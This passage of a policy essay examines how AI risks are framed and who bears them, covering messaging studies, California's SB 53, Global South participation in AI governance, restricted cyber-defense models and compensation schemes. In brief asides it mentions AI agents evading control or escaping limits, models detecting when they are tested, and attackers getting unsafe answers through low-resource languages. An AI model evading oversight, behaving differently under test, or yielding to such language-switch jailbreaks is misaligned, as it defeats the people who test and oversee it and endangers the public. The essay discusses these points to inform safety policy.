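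Other studies found no backlash. In *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?* (Fox, Choi and colleagues, 2022), 1,353 people in New York State read one of two articles shortly before the first vaccine was approved. One blamed racism for the unequal toll and urged special efforts to vaccinate minorities, while the other mentioned only health workers and other essential staff. Which article people read made no difference to whether they intended to get vaccinated, overall or within any racial or political group.

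In a randomized trial by Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021), Black and white adults watched doctors give advice about Covid-19, and some of the messages acknowledged racial inequity. The Harvard Gazette's *COVID messages from doctors change behavior across racial lines* (2021) reports that the specially written messages taught people no more about the disease than the ordinary ones, but made both groups more willing to donate to Covid-19 charities.

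The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black Americans Are More Concerned and More Willing to Take Action* describes two later experiments that come closest to a failed replication. Researchers at Cornell University led them, with about 9,500 adults in all. White participants who read about the causes of the disparities showed no backlash compared with those who read only about the disparities. This counts against the idea that explaining the causes provokes more backlash. Because everyone read about the disparities, the experiments can't show whether mentioning them backfires. They also took place in 2023 and early 2024, when people were less worried about Covid-19.

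These studies suggest that news of unequal harm can reduce some white Americans' support for protecting everyone, but that the effect is usually small and often absent.

### Would the same happen with AI?

People may react less badly to messages about AI because the precautions would burden them less. Masks and restaurant closures burden the people reading the article, while a rule that AI companies must test their models mostly doesn't. Readers who feel safe might object to masks and closures but not to the testing rule. However, they might not bother to support the rule either, and campaigners need support.

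The people AI harms may also seem less remote. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues explain their result partly by the comfort people take in comparing themselves with others who are worse off. An accountant who reads that AI will replace clerical workers may take less comfort in that comparison. But a message about harm in the Global South could make the risk seem more remote. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues cite research showing that Dutch Twitter posts were more likely to mention fear of Ebola when the outbreak was in North America than when it was in West Africa.

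The effect of a message may also depend on whether people have already made up their minds. Ali, Beramendi and colleagues (2026), in *Race, redistribution, and partisanship*, reminded Americans in October 2020 that Covid-19 had hit Black and Hispanic communities hardest. This reduced support for redistributive policies, mainly among Republicans. By March 2021 a stronger reminder no longer changed Republicans' views, though it still reduced other people's support for taxes on wealth and income.

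They explain this with a model in which a voter is unsure whether a policy is meant for everyone or mainly for another racial group:

change in support = *λ* × (1 − *π*) × *D*

*π* is the voter's initial estimate of the probability that the policy is for the other group, and *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1, grows with the voter's uncertainty. *D* is how much more or less the voter would like the policy if it were for that group. If *π* is 20 percent and *λ* is 0.5, a reminder about race raises the voter's estimate to 60 percent. If *π* is 90 percent and *λ* is 0.1, the reminder raises it only to 91 percent.

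Many voters probably don't yet know what their party thinks about AI, or whom AI laws are meant to help, so if the model is right, messages about who gets hurt could raise or lower support more now than later. The researchers built the model to fit results they already had, so it needs an independent test.

### Who worries about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that surveys consistently find more Americans concerned than excited about AI, though many say they are equally concerned and excited when a survey offers that option. People worry about job losses and threats to humanity's existence, but tend to be optimistic about some medical uses and about AI in criminal justice. That optimism is an average over the whole public, most of whom face little risk of a wrongful arrest. *The guarded engagement loop* reports that most Americans want more control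 over how AI is used in their lives, and that majorities have little trust in businesses to use it responsibly.

People in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did in a global survey that Abungu and colleagues cite. People in poorer countries may therefore worry less about AI, but that doesn't mean they are in less danger. They may expect to gain more from AI, especially where doctors and teachers are scarce.

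Worry may also depend on race and sex. In a 1994 study in the United States, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men rated a wide range of environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women and people of color did. Much of the gap came from about 30 percent of white men, who rated risks extremely low and tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people. These men may see less risk because they control and benefit from many of the technologies involved, or because they dislike the regulation that might follow if people took the dangers seriously.

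If the same pattern holds for AI, white men would on average worry less than other people about both extinction and bias. This would complicate the complaint that extinction is a worry of the privileged. Many of the best-known people who warn about extinction are white men, but they could be more worried than most white men.

### Choosing between the messages

The message that everyone is at risk gives comfortable people a selfish reason to act, which is why Chakrabarty preferred it for climate change. It is accurate about extinction, but for most smaller dangers it is true only in the sense that nobody's risk is zero, and it can hide who will be hurt first. A government that believed it might spend its whole budget on securing AI models and nothing on vaccines for poor countries. It may not be the more persuasive message either, because a threat to the whole world can seem too remote. Skinner-Dorkenoo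 and colleagues cite a finding that people supported climate policy less after reading about a threat to the entire world than after reading about one to their own community.

A warning that the poor will be hit first is often more exact than a warning to everyone, and it shows governments where help will be needed. But it may be wrong about some dangers, since the first people to lose their jobs to AI could be office workers in rich countries. It can also lead better-off readers to think they are safe. How campaigners describe the disadvantaged may matter too. Rutgers' *Does Framing Climate Change as a Racial Issue Backfire?* suggests that messages about class may build broader support for climate policy than messages about race, but warns that leaving race out omits an important part of the story.

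A message could accurately explain both that everyone is at risk and that some people are at greater risk, if it covered one danger at a time. For example: "A virus made with AI could reach any family in any country. Families who can't stay home from work, or who have to wait longest for a vaccine, would be most likely to lose someone. Keeping AI from helping anyone make such a virus would protect us all." A message about jobs would need different details, because different people would be hurt first.

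No one seems to have tested a message like this about AI. *Centering historically minoritized populations to design effective messaging about an evidence-based policy* (2025) is the nearest test, and it used messages about a redistributive tax policy. Some people read only a description of the policy, some also read that it would benefit everyone, and some also read that it would benefit everyone and especially racial minorities. Both messages about who would benefit raised support among Black and Hispanic people. Among white people, the message about everyone raised support slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations. The message that also mentioned minorities did not reduce support among white people or Republicans.

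Mentioning minorities may still provoke a backlash. In *Testing message strategies that minimize White Americans' backlash to racial equity information*, Wicke, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the same two kinds of message among 871 white Americans. Those who read that a policy would especially help minorities felt more anger and agreed more with harmful stereotypes than those who read only that it would help everyone. They also thought the government was less responsible for dealing with poverty. The researchers' analysis suggests that these reactions indirectly reduce support for the policy.

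A good test for AI would compare a message about the risk to everyone, one about the risk to the disadvantaged, one about both, and a neutral description of the same policy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, researchers would need about 600 people per message in each country or social group they wanted to study separately.

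## Who decides, who is protected and who pays

Lawmakers, unlike campaigners who call AI a danger to everyone, have to specify how large a disaster must be for a law to cover it. Their choice affects whose losses the law recognizes.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, one of the first laws on catastrophic risk from AI. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the AI gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

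The definition determines which dangers large AI companies have to plan for and affects which incidents they have to report to the state, but it doesn't settle who gets compensation.

The casualty threshold counts rich and poor people equally, but the dollar threshold doesn't. If an AI agent acting on its own emptied the bank accounts of 501 rich families, taking $2 million from each, the loss would be just over $1 billion and would count as a catastrophe. If it took $900 from each of a million poor families, and that was all they had, the loss would be $900 million and would not count. The Mumbai flood's cost to the city's marginalized residents would reach only a quarter of the dollar threshold.

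The law favors the rich less than this suggests. A fall in share prices doesn't count as a loss of property. The $1 billion property threshold is also high compared with the casualty threshold of 50 people. At the $8 million per life that the US Environmental Protection Agency has used, 50 lives would be worth $400 million. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and legislators later halved it without changing the property threshold.

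Other parts of the definition may exclude more of the harm that poor people suffer. Property includes intangible property, so stolen savings presumably count, but income a street trader loses while a payment system is down may not. The harm must also come from a single incident, which leaves out harm that builds up case by case. If a welfare agency's software wrongly cut off benefits to 100,000 families over five years, the law would not treat this as a catastrophe, however much they lost. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military strike planned with AI.

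There is still a good case for simple thresholds. Companies need to know what to plan for before anyone is hurt, and a judge needs to be able to check afterwards whether a threshold was crossed. Coroners already count deaths, and insurers add up damage. A threshold based on hardship would require knowing the incomes of victims nobody has identified yet. It would also need a rule for how much less a dollar matters to a richer person, which a company's lawyers could dispute for years.

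California's legislators evidently valued simplicity in deciding whom their AI safety law covers. Each year a state department must review which models and developers are covered, and consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The review doesn't include the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law currently applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies at about five to eight. The legislators conceded that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks later.

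Legislators could make the definition fairer and keep it simple by also counting people who lose income or essential services. For example, an incident might qualify if more than 100,000 people lost three months' income or went two weeks without power, water or payments. These losses would be harder to verify than deaths, but officials would not have to compare what a dollar is worth to different people.

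### Who gets a say

People all over the world use the models that California regulates, but few of them can vote there. Most research on preventing an AI catastrophe has also focused on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that this focus overlooks countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore, which could considerably influence whether dangerous AI gets built.

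Companies might train advanced AI in countries such as India, and a government can set conditions for supercomputers and data centers on its own territory. Abungu, Malonza and Adan note that in 2023 India had the world's 75th most powerful supercomputer, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centers there within ten years. Companies had mostly trained their largest models close to home. But training involves much less traffic with users than running a finished chatbot, so distance does not necessarily rule a country out.

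AI companies rely on people to rate their models' answers. Some of this work is done in poorer countries, whose governments could regulate it. Programmers in these countries could also take a model that anyone can download and modify it to be more dangerous, and only their own governments could stop them.

The last reason is diplomatic. Poorer countries have influenced climate negotiations by arguing that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and they have influenced drug patent rules by arguing that public health matters more than intellectual property. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Governments that believed this might build such AI themselves and resist rules that would slow it down.

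The argument about training looks weaker than it did in 2023. The United States now has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. A country that imposed strict conditions might also lose its data centers and rating work to a neighbor. The arguments about modified models and diplomacy are stronger because they don't depend on attracting investment, but under all of these arguments India would have more influence than Chad.

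*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written by Adan before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, also reviews the arguments for leaving most countries out. It accepts that small groups agree faster and that most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies. Rules written by a small group can also spread. More than 130 countries eventually joined a plan for a global minimum tax that began among richer ones.

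Adan thinks the case for wider participation is stronger than policymakers realize. As AI gets cheaper and spreads, lasting rules will need the support of many more countries, and those left out at the start may distrust the rules and refuse to join later. Similar distrust seems to have helped defeat two earlier treaties led by rich countries, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods. Excluded countries might also form a rival coalition. Some of them have expertise that richer countries lack, for instance from preparing AI training data. People affected by an AI system also ought to have a say in its rules.

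Whether a small group of countries should set the rules or wait for the rest depends on the danger. If only a few companies could build a superintelligence, an agreement between the United States and China would remove most of the risk, and it might be reckless to wait for 190 other governments. Tools for designing biological agents need far less computing power. One country that let anybody publish them could undo the precautions of all the others, so a small group can't solve that problem alone. Even where a small group could act effectively, it would be risking the lives of people who had not agreed. It could promise to renegotiate the terms as other countries joined, but members with an advantage would have little reason to do so.

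### What New Delhi and Geneva produced

India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration that called for wider access to AI. The initiatives it listed were voluntary, and no country gained a right to computing power or a say in how companies build their models.

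On July 1 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which has 40 members from every region, released its first report. The panel found that "AI risks are unevenly distributed across populations and countries" and that many present harms fall disproportionately on people who were already disadvantaged. It also warned of catastrophe, because no one has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In a United Nations (2026) press release, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio added that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

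It also reported that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Poverty is only one reason governments have little influence. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a gap between the AI superpowers and middle powers, as well as developing countries.

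The panel's report has large gaps. The UN General Assembly barred the panel from covering military AI, where the evidence that harm falls on weaker countries is most direct. The panel found more than 40 types of tools for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence about which work. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence.

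Governments discussed the report in Geneva on July 6 and 7, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries, which means that many of the 118 previously absent countries must have attended. The United States took part only at working level.

People and organizations had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) took a position similar to that of governments, calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It asked for benefit-sharing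 and objected to letting a handful of large economies decide the rules.

The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw emerging agreement on four points:

- AI is promising if countries build the capacity to use it as well as getting access.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment.
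- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and children's safety in particular, at every stage.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of this is binding. The Global Network Initiative reports that one co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, considered the creation of a UN platform the main achievement. The platform may not last, since the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

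Rival groups are forming. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Another 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Adan's warning about competing coalitions seems to be coming true, even though every country was invited to Geneva.

### Who gets the best defenses

Since April 2026, AI developers have offered their strongest models for finding software weaknesses only to selected technology companies, banks and other organizations, to keep the models away from attackers.

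People outside this group have benefited too. The UN panel reports that within weeks the models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security fixes to the Firefox browser rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April. A village clinic that uses Firefox gets those fixes free with its next update. A few defenders who repair widely used software can protect millions of people who will never use the models, and this is the best argument for restricted access.

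The argument doesn't apply to software that the selected organizations have no reason to examine. They may never look at a mobile money service in East Africa or a tax database that a ministry built for itself. An old phone also stays vulnerable if its maker has stopped issuing updates. Poorer countries probably depend more on systems like these, so restricted access is likely to protect them less.

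Governments have put their own countries first. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate repairs. The order sets up no such arrangement between American developers and other countries.

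Giving access to every hospital and payment company that asked would also increase the risk of misuse, and the victims could be anywhere. As an invented example, suppose each organization with access had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker misuse the model, independently of the others. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 39 percent. Adding another 500 would raise it to over 99 percent.

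Regional security centers would be a better way to widen access. If 20 centers joined the original 50 organizations, the chance of a failure would rise to about 51 percent, which is still a considerable increase. But each center could check the hospitals, power grids and payment systems of several countries and send fixes to their operators without giving them the model. Developers could choose which systems to check first based on how many people depend on them and how hard it would be for those people to cope without them, rather than on which customer is largest.

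The centers would still rely on a foreign company, which could withdraw access or come under pressure from its government to do so. At the Geneva meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for locked-in access to AI for developing countries. For defensive models, this could mean a contract that requires long notice before access ends, giving a country time to find a replacement.

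### Who pays for the harm

Leaving people harmed by AI without compensation would be hard to justify, since the Delphi survey found that the groups most vulnerable to AI's risks are not the ones most responsible for addressing them.

Liability makes a company pay the people it has harmed, which gives it a reason to be careful. But courts often base part of the compensation on lost earnings, so a company could owe far more for injuring an accountant in Toronto than for injuring a call-center worker in Manila. The worker might also have to sue in a foreign court and prove which of several AI agents caused the injury. The UN panel points out that AI agents can do harm without any identifiable person overseeing them.

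New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of what a developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If courts took this to mean more likely than not, a company that knowingly ran a 5 percent risk of killing a million people might escape liability. California's SB 53 uses a broader standard, "foreseeable and material" risk, but it imposes civil penalties on companies that break its rules and creates no fund for victims.

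Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. If a disaster would already bankrupt a company, the threat of damages gives it no further reason to prevent a worse one.

**Insurance** can pay victims sooner, but usually only those who could afford a policy. The poor in Mumbai had none. Governments could instead require AI companies to insure themselves against harm to others, so that victims without their own insurance could be paid. But insurers rely on losses not all happening at once, and one fault in a widely used model could lead to claims everywhere on the same day. The United States partly addresses this problem for nuclear accidents by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool. Federal law also limits their total liability, and taxpayers or victims bear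 any loss above that limit.

**Benefit-sharing** gives people at risk something in advance. Under the pandemic agreement that the World Health Organization's members adopted in May 2025, countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, with at least half of that share donated. But governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt that annex. Adopting the agreement therefore didn't entitle anyone to doses. Export bans like India's in 2021 could also delay deliveries.

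Poor countries have something to trade in the pandemic agreement because drug companies need their pathogen samples, but they have less to offer AI companies. The South Centre complains that developing countries risk depending on foreign AI trained on their own national data. A country can't easily bargain with data that companies already have, so it might do better to offer things they still need, such as minerals, sites for data centers or access to its market.

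**Compensation funds** can pay people without making them prove who was at fault. Governments agreed in 2022 to set one up for loss and damage from climate change, after poor countries had asked for help for about three decades. By the end of 2025 it had received less than $800 million in pledges and had only just invited applications for its first $250 million. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that loss and damage in developing countries could reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges would cover less than 0.3 percent of the lower figure. Rich countries also insisted that contributions were voluntary and implied no liability.

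The climate fund is slow mainly because it depends on donations. An AI fund could instead collect a small charge on companies' revenue, starting before a disaster happens. The UN panel puts the combined revenue of several leading AI companies at more than $70 billion a year. A 1 percent charge would raise over $700 million annually, nearly as much as the climate fund's total pledges in its first years. That would be far too little for a catastrophe, but it could help people who lose their jobs or savings in smaller disasters. The panel mentions Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI as a way to pay for computing power and skills, so that fund seems meant more for development than for compensation.

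### Do the two aims compete?

Preventing extinction and protecting the disadvantaged sometimes compete for the same people and money. If a regulator has only ten AI specialists and assigns them all to test whether models can help people build weapons, none are left to audit welfare software. But some of the most useful measures would serve both aims.

Outside testing, especially in languages that companies neglect, would help protect both the people who speak those languages and everyone else. The UN panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A model that refuses in English to help make a virus might therefore agree in another language, and an attacker anywhere could exploit this with a translation program. Testing in more languages could also catch errors that endanger the people who speak them. In Tigrinya, which 7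 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Testers still have to look for both kinds of danger, because a test for help with weapons won't reveal that a lending model rejects tailors who take cash. Models can also sometimes detect tests, and companies may not let outsiders test their models. An early version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and report how far they involved them.

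When an AI agent escapes its limits, incident reporting can let other developers know about a dangerous fault and let victims know that they need to protect themselves. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but these rules might not have made the company act sooner. The breach apparently injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it may not have met California's definition. Any report would also have gone to California, which keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymized summaries. Companies should have to tell the affected government directly. This would matter most to countries without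 their own security center, which might otherwise never find out.

Slowing AI down creates a more serious conflict, because many poor countries want more AI, and delay could lead to deaths among the worst-off people. The conflict is smaller if governments limit only the training of more powerful models. AI has already helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and a limit on new frontier models need not affect that program. According to the panel, the screening prevented blindness because patients could also get follow-up treatment. Rich countries that wanted a slowdown could offset part of the harm by paying for clinics, electricity and wider use of existing AI. But if later models would have been much better at medical care, the delay would still harm some patients.

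Downloadable models create another conflict. A poor country can adapt them to its own languages, store sensitive data locally and keep using them if relations with the developer's government worsen. Developers in the Global South have used them to predict crop yields and read medical scans. But users can remove the safeguards, and no one can recall a model after its release. Governments could let developers release models for download if they pass tests for dangerous abilities, and guarantee poorer countries supervised access to the rest. This would reduce the conflict, but countries would lose some of the independence that makes downloadable models attractive.

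Limiting who can build advanced AI could also mean that its benefits are shared less equally and fewer people control it. A treaty that confined the best chips to a few monitored data centers would make it easier to prevent loss of control of AI, but every other country would depend on the governments that hosted those centers. The host governments could reduce this dependence by admitting foreign inspectors and reserving some computing time for other countries. Neither step would require more companies to build dangerous models.
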